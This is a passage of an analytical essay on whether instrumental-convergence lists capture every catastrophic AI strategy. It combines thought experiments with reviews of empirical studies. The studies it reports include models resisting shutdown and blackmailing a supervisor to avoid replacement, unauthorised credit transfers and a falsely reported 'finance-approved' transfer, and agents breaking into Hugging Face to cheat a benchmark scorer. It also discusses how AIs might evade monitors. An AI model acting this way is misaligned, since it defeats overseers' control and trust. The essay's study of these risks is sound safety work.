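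Suppose that without the threat there was a 20% chance of an attack. With the threat, there is a 1% chance that the rival attacks anyway and a 1% chance that the AI mistakes a power failure for an attack. The threat serves the AI's old goal, since it raises the chance of avoiding trouble from 80% to 98%. But it is terrible for everyone else, because a 20% chance of losing some computers has become a 2% chance that the AI will release a collection of deadly viruses.

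This plan reverses both goal preservation and deception, since the AI changes its own goal and must reveal its threat for the threat to deter anyone. The defender's best reply is that self-preservation explains why the AI changed its goal, because the threat was a way of protecting its computers. This explains the decision to change well, but it explains the release less directly, because the release happens after the computers are gone and serves only the new goal. So the list covers the motive indirectly. It covers the conduct too, provided that observers recognise a threat as a form of self-protection. They might not if they were looking for an AI that resisted changes to its goals and hid its intentions, because an AI that openly changed its goals and invited inspection would look reassuring.

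The other exceptions seem less dangerous, or dangerous for reasons that other cases already show. An AI might adopt its operators' hatred of a neighbouring country because they keep only AIs that share it. It would then value harm to that country as a final goal, and the listed subgoals would explain how it acquired that goal but not why it acted on it.

An AI that ran chemical plants might delete a rule about protecting the atmosphere to save memory, because the rule had never applied. Omohundro's efficiency drive would explain this. But such a rule takes up very little memory, and a capable agent that cared about the atmosphere would notice how much was at stake if the rule ever did apply. The need to save memory is therefore a weak reason to expect a catastrophe.

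### Harm that is nobody's strategy

An AI could also cause a catastrophe that contributes nothing to its goal. Suppose an AI that wants higher crop yields designs a cheap fertiliser, and farmers all over the world adopt it. The fertiliser raises yields, but over the next twenty years it also makes most people infertile. The AI didn't know this would happen, and it didn't resist anyone or gain anything beyond its research budget.

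The harm from making fertiliser is a side effect, but so is much of the harm that the list is supposed to explain. When the pi calculator takes the matter that people are made of, it isn't trying to kill them. A defender who dismisses the fertiliser case as an accident, because the list is only supposed to cover strategies, should therefore also stop counting the side effects of gathering resources in the list's favour.

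The defender can instead distinguish the cases by what the AI knows. The pi calculator would know that people would die and go ahead anyway, while the fertiliser AI had no idea that anyone would be harmed. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't exclude every such case. If the fertiliser AI had foreseen the infertility and cared only about yields, it would have knowingly chosen a dangerous plan whose motive is not on the list. Its actions might not be on the list either, unless someone asked about safety and it had to lie.

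Sometimes no single AI has a dangerous plan, knowingly or unknowingly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could permanently lose influence over their civilisation without any AI trying to take it from them. People influence the economy and the state partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't work without them. Firms have to pay people to work, and they have to make things people will buy. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up roughly 70% of the economy.

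If AI did nearly all the work, people would lose the influence that wages give them. A company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. Governments that got their revenue from taxing AI companies would depend less on their citizens, much as some oil states do now. They would also need fewer human police officers and soldiers, who can now refuse orders. In the mildest version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the worst, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can always outbid them.

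Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen while each AI does what its owner asked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. This makes it hard to say which plan is dangerous. If 10,000 AI systems each took over a small share of society's decisions, removing any one of them would make almost no difference, so either none of their plans is dangerous or all of them are slightly dangerous.

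A defender of the list can reply that institutions, rather than AIs, pursue the listed subgoals in this story. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states might come to optimise for "their own persistence and power", and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. This is self-preservation and resource acquisition, so the reply accounts for much of the conduct and part of the process. However, an institution run partly by people is not an AI with a final goal, and a company that replaces its staff because its competitors have done so may only be trying to stay in business. Someone who inspected each AI separately for signs of power-seeking might find none.

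Gradual disempowerment needn't involve a dangerous AI strategy, so it doesn't refute the claim that the list covers all of them. But it shows that ruling out the listed strategies isn't enough to rule out catastrophe from AI.

### Whether human resistance brings these plans back onto the list

One reply to almost all of these cases is that people would try to stop a catastrophe if they saw it coming, so an AI would have to deceive or overpower them, whatever its final goal. Even an AI that wanted to die would have to keep running until it had carried out its plan. If this is right, nearly every catastrophic plan requires resources, concealment and temporary survival, and the AI's unusual motive makes little difference.

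The argument is strong when an AI starts with little power and its plan takes time. An AI that wants people to suffer but controls only an office's email system can't do much until it acquires something more dangerous. If it wants to spread a disease, it needs materials, equipment and probably human helpers, and any of these could expose it. A shutdown-seeking AI without a bomb would also need to acquire some means of causing harm. In such cases, the argument shows that the listed subgoals cover the AI's conduct, though never its motives, because needing a laboratory doesn't explain why an AI wants people dead.

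But resistance can only make a difference if people notice the danger and respond before the damage becomes irreversible. When an AI already controls nuclear missiles, the first visible sign may be the launch, and a long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Resistance would come too late to force the AI to hide anything or gain more power. The same is true if billions of people depend on an AI that switches itself off, since nobody can compel a machine to run after it has stopped.

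Resistance can also make plans outside the list more attractive. In the missile example, the AI launched at once because an officer might have caught it preparing. Goldstein and Robinson use similar reasoning to argue that a shutdown-seeking AI wouldn't disempower people, because trying to do so would invite them to interfere. This is reassuring if an AI has a harmless way to reach its goal, but if every route is harmful, it has a reason to prefer the one that gives people the least chance to react, which may be the one that needs no new resources. Better monitoring of power-seeking could therefore prevent many catastrophes and still leave single acts as a larger share of the remaining danger.

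The reply has a different weakness when harm comes slowly. People have time to resist gradual disempowerment, but they may not agree that anything is wrong, and many profit from each step. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. For example, people who lost their wages could ask the state to share out the wealth that AI produced. They would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

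In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment underestimate people, because they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as political movements and open conflict. People respond to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it has done, so they may organise against AI long before it has replaced them. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide into disempowerment without a fight. But the people who resisted might still lose, and Jedlička suggests that the most serious disruption may come from people's reactions to the approach of advanced AI as well as from AI itself. AIs also might not have to deceive or overpower anyone, since the resisters' main opponents might be other people who wanted to keep using AI.

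The table gives a verdict on each case, assuming that the plan goes as described.

| Case | Listed subgoals absent or reversed | Motives covered? | Conduct covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI values harm but has little power | none, if its goal is ambitious | not for the harm itself | yes |
| AI launches missiles it already controls | all | no | no |
| AI gains power in order to be switched off | lasting self-preservation | yes, as a means | yes |
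| AI destroys the world to end its own existence | self-preservation | no | only if it must first acquire the means |
| AI switches itself off while people depend on it | self-preservation and resource acquisition | no | no |
| AI adopts a dangerous goal to make a threat credible | goal preservation and deception | at one remove | yes, if threats count as self-protection |
| AI knowingly causes harm as a side effect of its job | possibly all | no | only if it conceals the harm |
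| AI unknowingly causes harm as a side effect of its job | possibly all | outside the question | outside the question |
| Gradual disempowerment | possibly all, in any single AI | outside the question | partly, in institutions |

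## Strategies that humans lack the concepts to foresee

A person thought up every plan in the previous section, and a reader can follow how each one works. An AI that plans much better than people might find plans that nobody could have described beforehand, and these might not fit any list that people draw up. The argument has three steps:

1. An AI that plans much better than people will consider plans that people can't think of.
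2. People drew the categories on the list from plans that they could think of.
3. Some of the AI's plans may therefore fit none of the categories.

This argument shows only that some plans may fall outside the list. To show that some do, it would need a further premise, that the categories don't apply to plans very different from the ones that suggested them. Categories often do apply that widely. People formed the idea of a predator by watching animals such as wolves and hawks, but biologists had no trouble applying it to deep-sea fish that nobody had imagined. The unforeseen plan would also have to be dangerous, and the AI would have to prefer it to every plan the list covers.

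### Predicting results without predicting moves

The first step relies on Vingean uncertainty, the difficulty of foreseeing a smarter agent's exact moves. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote that once people created minds greater than their own, the world would "pass beyond our understanding". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defends a narrower claim using Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves, although they had good reason to expect it to beat nearly everyone.

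This argument applies only to exact moves. Someone can predict that Deep Blue will usually bring its knights out early without being able to play like Deep Blue. So we might know the category of an AI's plan without knowing the plan. This is why Arbital's page on instrumental convergence describes convergence as a caveat to Vingean uncertainty.

Arbital also explains how the plans we can think of limit which unimagined plans an AI would choose. An AI that faced no opposition might make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading as far as possible and converting all the matter it reached. If it plans better than we do, we should expect it to make at least that many, whatever it does. It would leave the matter alone only if it had a plan that made even more paperclips. It would therefore choose an unimagined plan outside the list of convergent subgoals only if that plan worked better than the best one we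 can think of inside the list.

That standard is high when nobody opposes the AI, but much lower when its operators are watching it closely. Suppose the operators have prepared for every plan we can think of for escaping their control, so that each has at most a 2% chance of success. An unfamiliar plan with a 3% chance would then be better. Unforeseen plans are most likely to matter where people have done the most to block the foreseeable ones.

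Arbital describes a related problem called the nearest unblocked strategy. When developers amend an AI's goal to rule out a harmful plan, the AI may switch to the most similar plan that they forgot to rule out. For example, if they require it to have an off switch, it may build other AIs that don't have one. But a similar plan will usually serve the same function, so this is more a reason to expect narrow rules to fail than to expect unknown categories of strategy.

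### The novice and the chessboard

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't keep all its possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might do on the board. But the novice does know that the program won't reach out and upset the board.

The novice can be confident that the program won't upset the board without understanding chess, because the novice knows that it can only output moves and doesn't have an arm. An AI that can send messages, spend money, run code and hire people has far more options, so its situation resembles the part of the example in which the novice is lost. Yet the claim that every dangerous plan falls under a listed category is like the claim that the program won't upset the board, because both rule out everything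 beyond some boundary. To be as confident as the novice, we would need to know what the AI can affect, and we can't learn that from a list of subgoals.

Even an AI with a very narrow job is part of the wider world. Yudkowsky points out that a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the game. But if the machine could turn some of its transistors into a radio, it might get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. This strange plan would surprise the opponent, but its steps have ordinary functions. The machine gains access to a network, which the standard list of instrumental subgoals already covers, and then offers to pay someone for help.

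Yudkowsky adds that an AI doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to be unpredictable. It might surprise them despite being less competent overall, by searching a part of the space of plans that they find difficult to search. So the argument also applies to AIs that aren't superintelligent, although a less competent AI would be less likely to make its surprising plan work.

### Unknown mechanisms and familiar functions

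Sometimes we wouldn't recognise a plan as a good one even if we saw it, because it depends on facts we don't know. Yudkowsky calls this strong uncontainability. His example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They would understand bringing in cold river water, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

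A defender of the list can use the same example. People in the eleventh century also wanted cool houses, so the category "ways of cooling a house" already covered the air conditioner. The entries on the standard list are also defined by function. An AI that got energy from an undiscovered physical effect would still be acquiring resources, just as it would by burning coal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a resource as anything that makes further actions available, which can include things nobody has heard of.

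However, people also drew up the list of functions. An adviser to an eleventh-century king, listing what an ambitious rival would try to gain, would include things like land, grain, gold and soldiers, but not computing power. The defender can fairly say that computing power comes under "wealth", but the king's spies would be looking for granaries and would not recognise a data centre as important. Stretching a category to fit something new preserves its coverage but makes it less useful as a warning, as happened with the broad definitions of power.

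The defender would do better to derive the functions than to collect them. An agent that wants to be in a better position later can change itself, the things around it or what other agents do. Changing itself includes ensuring its survival, keeping its goals and thinking better. Changing the things around it includes gaining resources and improving technology, and influencing other agents includes deception, threats and trade. Everything in the world is either the agent, another agent or something else, so this division looks exhaustive whatever the laws of physics turn out to be. This is a good reason to expect few surprises among the subgoals that help an agent prepare, but it doesn't extend to plans that need no preparation, such as launching missiles the AI already controls.

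The division also depends on being able to tell where one agent ends and another begins. Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might swap memories, download skills and alter their personalities so freely that they would resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. There might be no clear answer to whether one of them had preserved itself. Bostrom proposes tracking their final values instead of their bodies or personalities, so goal preservation would still make sense even if self-preservation did not.

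Another assumption is that an agent can serve its goal only by changing something. Evidential decision theory doesn't make this assumption, since it recommends whatever action would be the best news about the world. Bostrom notes that an agent following the theory might believe that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe. It might then adopt an altruistic goal towards them, because its choice would be evidence that they had made the same one. The agent changes its goals, but the benefit doesn't come from any effect of that change. Philosophers have studied reasons of this kind in detail only since the 1960s, so a careful list of functions from 1900 would probably have left them out. This agent isn't dangerous, but the example shows that a division can look exhaustive until someone questions an unnoticed assumption.

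### Rival superintelligences and simulations

The presence of other superintelligences could change which subgoals are worth pursuing. Bostrom expects an agent with nearly any goal to have reason to colonise space if it has no serious rivals, because a single self-copying probe could start the process. But if an agent starts late, competitors may already have claimed everything within reach. An agent unsure whether it has rivals is harder to predict. Bostrom thinks its strategic reasons, which we don't yet fully understand, may importantly qualify his own examples of convergent subgoals.

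Such an AI might try not to attract attention. It might leave nearby stars alone because a distant rival could notice any large construction and attack. Someone watching for resource acquisition might then conclude that the AI was safe. But human radio signals could also reveal its position, so it would have the same reason to silence humanity. Few people would predict this behavior from seeing "self-preservation" on a list of instrumental subgoals, even though self-preservation would explain it afterwards.

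Bostrom's other possibility, an AI that believes it is living in a simulation, is just as hard to predict. The AI might guess that whoever runs the simulation is studying wars and will switch off any simulation that becomes too peaceful. Starting a war would then help the AI survive. This guess could easily be wrong, and an AI with a different guess might do the opposite, so we can't derive a single new subgoal from this possibility.

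Both cases show that a category can cover a plan without helping anyone anticipate it. They don't prove that a category is missing, because people can describe both and classify them as self-preservation.

### Why people stop searching early

Some gaps might exist only because nobody has looked hard enough. Yudkowsky uses "missing the weird alternative" for a mistake he thinks people often make about AI systems' goals. For example, someone proposes that an AI should produce as many smiles as possible and expects it to make people happy. They don't notice that it could produce far more by turning all the matter it can reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

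Yudkowsky suggests several explanations. People tend to look for plans they would be willing to carry out, so someone with a stuck jar doesn't consider dynamite. They also neglect plans that break familiar patterns, and hardly any everyday problem has a solution made of tiny molecular things. They may notice that happy people smile and never ask whether something else would produce more smiles. Others may be arguing for an outcome they want, as an employee might tell her boss that giving her a raise would be good for the project.

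People who compile lists of dangerous strategies could make the same mistakes, for instance by listing what an ambitious person would do with an AI's abilities. But Yudkowsky objects to the first explanation because chess players regularly look for moves they would hate their opponents to find. People can search from another agent's point of view if they make the effort, and they understand the smiley faces as soon as someone mentions them. A more careful search could fill gaps of this sort in the lists, but not gaps that depend on concepts humans are unable to form.

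An explanation of why people might have missed something is also not evidence that they did. Someone has to find an example of what they missed, as Yudkowsky did with the smiley faces.

### Unconceived alternatives in science

The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford tried to supply such evidence for scientific theories. Scientists often accept a theory after ruling out the alternatives they can think of, which works only if the right theory is among those they considered. Stanford's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes an earlier statement of the problem by the physicist Pierre Duhem. Duhem noted that if one of two contradictory theorems in geometry is false, the other must be true, but that ruling out the theory that light consists of projectiles doesn't prove that light is a wave, because light could be something nobody has imagined.

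Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly had evidence that also supported a later theory nobody had yet conceived. This happened at each stage as mechanics moved from Aristotle's theory to Descartes's, then to Newton's and later to modern theories. Similarly, Charles Darwin thought that parents' features directly caused their offspring's features, and didn't consider that inherited material might be a common cause of both. Stanford concludes that there are probably good alternatives to our present theories that nobody has conceived either, though he accepts that history can provide only fallible evidence for this.

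Defending the standard list by saying that every dangerous plan one can think of fits an entry relies on an inference of the same form. Lists of AI strategies also have a short history of omissions. Omohundro's 2008 list had no entry for concealment or for preventing rivals, while Arbital's has both. But people have understood lying and rivalry for thousands of years, so these omissions don't show that Omohundro lacked the necessary concepts. A new entry also doesn't refute the old ones the way a new theory of heredity refuted Darwin's. If the pattern continues, we should expect the lists to grow, but the current entries needn't be wrong.

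Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, objects that being bad at detecting something doesn't make it likely to be there. If people often fail to notice tigers, it doesn't follow that one is probably nearby. He also thinks that Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford studied theories that scientists later replaced, and the replacement will usually be one that nobody had conceived when scientists accepted the original. If a field has only a few plausible theories, each failure leaves fewer candidates, so later scientists are more likely to be right. Similarly, if plans can serve only a few broad functions, each addition to the list brings it closer to completion.

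The tiger comparison is less reassuring when applied to an AI that is trying to avoid detection. Such an AI has reason to look for plans that its overseers haven't considered, whereas the laws of physics don't depend on what physicists have overlooked. This doesn't prove that an unlisted category of strategy exists, but if one does, a capable AI's plan is more likely to fall into it than a plan chosen at random.

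Some of Stanford's other critics point out that science can correct individual scientists' oversights, and that it corrected those in his examples fairly quickly. People who study AI strategies can correct one another too, but they may not always get the chance. Scientists can still adopt a good theory after overlooking it for thirty years, whereas people might learn of an overlooked strategy only when an AI used it to cause a catastrophe. Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, replies to doubts like Stanford's by asking doubters to produce a rival explanation before expecting scientists to give up their confidence. It is reasonable to make a similar demand of someone who doubts the list, by asking for a dangerous plan that it doesn't cover. But nobody could meet that demand if the plan involved concepts that people lack, so failure to meet it isn't evidence against plans of that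 sort.

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, has a different reply to Stanford. He accepts that scientists regularly fail to conceive of later theories but argues that parts of the current ones survive. For example, physicists have changed their theories of the electron greatly but kept its negative charge. Chakravartty thinks we can identify the parts most likely to last because they describe properties whose effects we know well enough to use reliably in manipulating things.

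Our knowledge that computers need energy is of this kind, so an entry for acquiring energy should survive the discovery of plans that nobody has imagined. But Chakravartty's argument only supports keeping the entries already on a list, and doesn't show that the list is complete. For example, physicists continued to attribute charge to electrons after discovering that they also have spin, but knowing about the charge had given nobody a reason to expect spin.

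### What nobody can imagine

Stanford's scientists did eventually conceive of the theories they had missed. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, asks whether some things might be permanently beyond human thought. He compares us to a paramecium, a single-celled organism that can't conceive of a question. Humans might be unable to imagine some equally basic tool for understanding reality. This would differ from ordinary ignorance, such as never being able to know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, because we understand what that number would mean.

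Wolpert gives several reasons to suspect that we have such limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution probably gave our ancestors only the abilities that were useful enough to justify the energy they used. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols, and he finds it suspicious that a tool people developed for talking to one another could describe all of reality. He also notes that every other species lacks some ability needed to understand what human science has discovered, and infers that we probably lack something too. He admits that this statistical argument is crude. No other species has writing or mathematics, and these may make us so different that we can learn little about human limits from other species.

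Even if Wolpert is right about physical reality, a list of dangerous strategies has to cover much less than everything that exists. However strange an AI's methods were, a dangerous plan would have to end in mass death or in people's lasting loss of control over their future, and people can understand both. Similarly, if a gardener drains a pond to build a tennis court, the paramecia in it die in a familiar way, by drying out, for a reason they can't understand. A complete list of catastrophic outcomes is therefore much easier to defend than a complete list of the ways to reach them.

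People can follow Wolpert's own example of a bizarre strategy, in which one AI could extort money from another by threatening to give it money. The AIs make binding agreements in software, which other AIs can read before the agreements take effect. In a simplified version, B is about to lend A a machine. A would earn $10 by returning the machine and only $8 by keeping it, so B expects to get it back. C then threatens to bind itself to pay A $5 if A keeps the machine. A would now earn $13 by keeping it, so B would refuse to lend it and A would get nothing. A would therefore pay C almost $10 to withdraw the offer. C's threat is a form of resource acquisition, but a monitor that looked for threats of harm would miss it because C only offers to give money.

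Wolpert says that people can't compute, in general, what will happen when AIs start making such agreements. His claim is only that no one method works for every case, and many particular agreements, including this one, are easy to predict. He is more persuasive when he points to the flash crash of 2010, in which simple trading programs took about 1,000 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes without any of them needing a plan beyond human understanding.

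Wolpert concedes that, with our present abilities, we can't settle whether inconceivable structures are an important part of reality, because we can never rule them out and our limits prevent us from confirming them. He considers the objection that this makes the question as empty as asking whether ghosts exist, but replies that such structures could still affect what we observe, and that we may eventually learn about them, perhaps by asking more capable AIs. We could also ask such an AI whether the list of dangerous strategies has gaps. If it described a new strategy, people might be able to check the description. If it said there were no gaps, we would have to trust it, even though an AI that intended to exploit a gap would give the same answer.

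### How much a failed search can prove

AIs may use strategies that humans lack the concepts to foresee. This is a good reason to reject any proof that convergent subgoals cover every dangerous strategy if the proof depends on nobody having thought of an exception. It is a weaker objection to a proof derived from principles, where the danger is a false assumption, such as that agents can only serve their goals by changing something.

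The argument gives us hardly any evidence that a missing category exists, because we would fail to conceive of one whether or not it existed. Suppose, for example, that we initially think there is a 50% chance that the list is complete, a 25% chance that it has a gap people could find, and a 25% chance that it has a gap beyond human concepts. We then carry out a search that would find the first kind of gap 80% of the time, and it finds nothing.

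| Possibility | Before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| The list is complete | 50% | 62.5% |
| It has a gap that people could find | 25% | 6.25% |
| It has a gap beyond human concepts | 25% | 31.25% |

The search makes both completeness and an inconceivable gap more likely, because we would find nothing in either case. Even a perfect search would leave a one in three chance of such a gap. That figure depends on the 25% we started with, and the arguments of Yudkowsky, Stanford and Wolpert don't establish what the starting figure should be. Someone who thinks plans can serve only a few broad functions could reasonably start at 1%, and a perfect search would then leave them at a little over 1%.

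## What the conduct of AI systems shows so far

Thought experiments can show that the list has gaps, but not which plans real AI systems tend to choose. Since 2025, researchers have tested language models for several of the listed behaviours and have also found harmful behaviour they weren't looking for. A listed subgoal might explain such behaviour or only describe it. For example, an AI that disables its off switch might be trying to preserve itself, or it might have misunderstood an instruction.

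### Tests built from the list

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks for language models. The tasks fall into six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, running copies of the model, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. Another language model reads each answer and judges whether it contains reasoning of this kind.

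*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) found that two models gave a smaller share of instrumental answers at the end of training than after its first stage. If models work out for themselves that survival and deception are useful, we might instead expect more of both as developers train them harder to achieve objectives. The smaller model was OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. After it had learned to imitate example answers, 25% of its answers counted as instrumental. The share rose to 38% after training on comparisons between answers, and to 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as maths and coding, then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger model from the same family, it fell from 36% to 22% between the first stage and the last.

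This suggests that such answers depend more on the details of training than on how well a model pursues objectives. But the numbers aren't very reliable. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, barely better than chance. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words), so a copy that reasoned longer might have looked safer only because it hadn't finished. Alparslan and colleagues warn that a positive score doesn't show that a model has the corresponding goal. At most, the test measures how often a model's answers fit the list.

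InstrumentalEval also can't reveal anything that the list of classic convergent subgoals omits, because its six groups, three of which concern some form of deception, come from that list. None of the groups would cover a model openly saying that it would cut off a town's electricity because it liked the result, so a model that gave many answers like this could still get a perfect safety score. To find omissions, researchers would have to collect harmful behaviour of every kind first and then check how much of it the list covers.

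### Shutdown resistance

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested self-preservation more directly in 2025. In its experiment, a model solves a series of maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. Partway through, it learns that the next request will shut down its machine. It can make the request anyway and leave the remaining problems unsolved, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. As Thorstad reports, Palisade tested thirteen models, and the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

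Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user told the models to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the user added that it should comply even if this interrupted its task. It fell to 2% only when the user said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

A team at Google DeepMind argued that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In three leading models, resistance disappeared when the team also explained how to shut down, which was to ask for the next problem as usual. It also disappeared when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive, which should have made them resist more.

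BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication with OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions modelled on DeepMind's, though the true rate with the latter could still be as high as about 3%. Confusion may not be the whole explanation, because Palisade's instructions had already asked the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task".

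The two teams may disagree less than they appear to, because Palisade's researchers don't claim that the models valued survival for its own sake. They think the models were largely trying to finish the task. If so, the list of convergent subgoals explains the behaviour well, since staying on was a means of solving the remaining problems. But the DeepMind team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often took the shutdown notice for part of the puzzle. When a model interferes with a shutdown because it thinks doing so is the real test, self-preservation describes its behaviour but doesn't explain it.

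The behavior in another 2025 experiment is harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave a Claude 4 model access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In another version, the researchers gave models no explicit goal and told them their replacement would have the same priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail.

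On Bostrom's account, an agent has little reason to protect itself if a successor will pursue the same goals at least as well. The usual argument for self-preservation therefore doesn't explain the blackmail, even though the blackmail was a form of self-preservation. Some models wrote that the replacement might not really share their priorities, in which case the argument would apply. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical without giving a reason.

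### Shortcuts that models take when they help

Researchers need to change how useful an action is and see whether the behaviour changes to get stronger evidence that models reason from means to ends. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, did this with ten newer models. They built seven simulated office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of money for its cloud services, and the model could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could tamper with the controls that are about to switch off its machine. Each model did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

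The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never took the shortcut. The table shows how often all ten models took it under six of the conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful but forbidden | 1.9% |
| Same, with task success described as critical | 1.9% |
| Same, but with a vague policy on the shortcut | 6.7% |
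| Shortcut useful and permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure doesn't work | 17.6% |

Models with permission to take the shortcut almost never did so unless it helped, and use of the shortcut increased greatly when nothing else would work. Both findings support the view that models took it as a means to an end. A second review supported 83 of the 86 cases. In 78 of them, the model connected the shortcut with its task in ordinary prose, and in 74 it had tried the approved procedure first.

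So the list explains some of this behaviour, at least where the shortcut involved gaining resources or resisting shutdown. But each model was pursuing a task that people had given it, and an action that helps with one task may not help with most goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues apply their label to the type of action and don't claim to know its cause. They found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. In a few runs the model's final report was false, as when Gemini 3 Flash described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". The researchers caution that this doesn't establish deliberate deception.

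### Emergent misalignment

The list explains less well a finding that nobody predicted from it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security flaws and not tell the user about them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including malicious advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. This effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

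Some of the model's answers were deceptive, and the list covers deception. But telling a user that AIs should enslave people doesn't gain the model any resources or protect it from anything. If anything, it makes the developers more likely to retrain the model, so a model that was reasoning about how to gain power would have done better not to say it. It is also hard to think of a goal that would require both flawed code and openly malicious advice.

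A learned character explains the combination more easily. Language models learn from text by many kinds of people, and someone who secretly puts security flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too. A model that learns to write like such a person may also pick up that person's other traits. This would also explain why the security class made a difference, because a helpful person might write flawed code for a student who asked for it.

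Later work on the cause is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere, but they didn't find a convincing case. They also found that a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a prompt, helped predict its later behavior. The activations for a test question before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer that question afterwards. Training questions and test questions also shifted the activations in fairly similar ways. These results suggest that narrow training strengthens something already present in the model, which could be a character or a simpler tendency to produce harmful text.

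### Habit or reasoning

Habit could also explain some of the behaviour that looks like self-preservation. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model might keep working past a shutdown notice without reasoning about what would happen if it were off. The models that wrote that self-preservation was critical may have been repeating what AIs say in fiction, or what people say about themselves.

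Fortune (2026) reports that models also acted to prevent the shutdown of other models in an experiment by University of California researchers, who call this peer preservation. An agent might protect others because they share its goals, but the researchers suggest that the models might be copying people's instinct to protect those they care about, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If so, the behaviour resembles an entry on the list of convergent instrumental subgoals but has a motive that the list doesn't contain.

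AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues more generally that language models tend to have roughly human goals, and don't seem to maximise anything, because they mostly learned to reason by imitating people. The essay makes an exception for reasoning models, which are also trained in a stage that rewards correct answers however the model reaches them. Developers now rely heavily on such training, which could produce less human strategies.

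Several kinds of evidence would count against the habit explanation. A habit should persist when it stops being useful, but models in the office tasks nearly always ignored a useless shortcut. This evidence isn't decisive, because a habit of doing whatever finishes the task would produce the same pattern. Researchers would have stronger evidence if they gave models many unrelated goals and each model began to protect its computing power only when doing so served its goal. Similarly, if a model with emergent misalignment hid its malicious opinions whenever it expected retraining, its behavior would be hard to dismiss as playing a villain.

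The two explanations are also compatible. A model might get a goal from its character and then reason about how to achieve it. In that case the list would be a better guide to the model's later steps than to its goal.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

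OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to Redwood Research's copy of the report, the benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Many agents realised that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out what the data must be, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them for getting it improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how this scorer worked.

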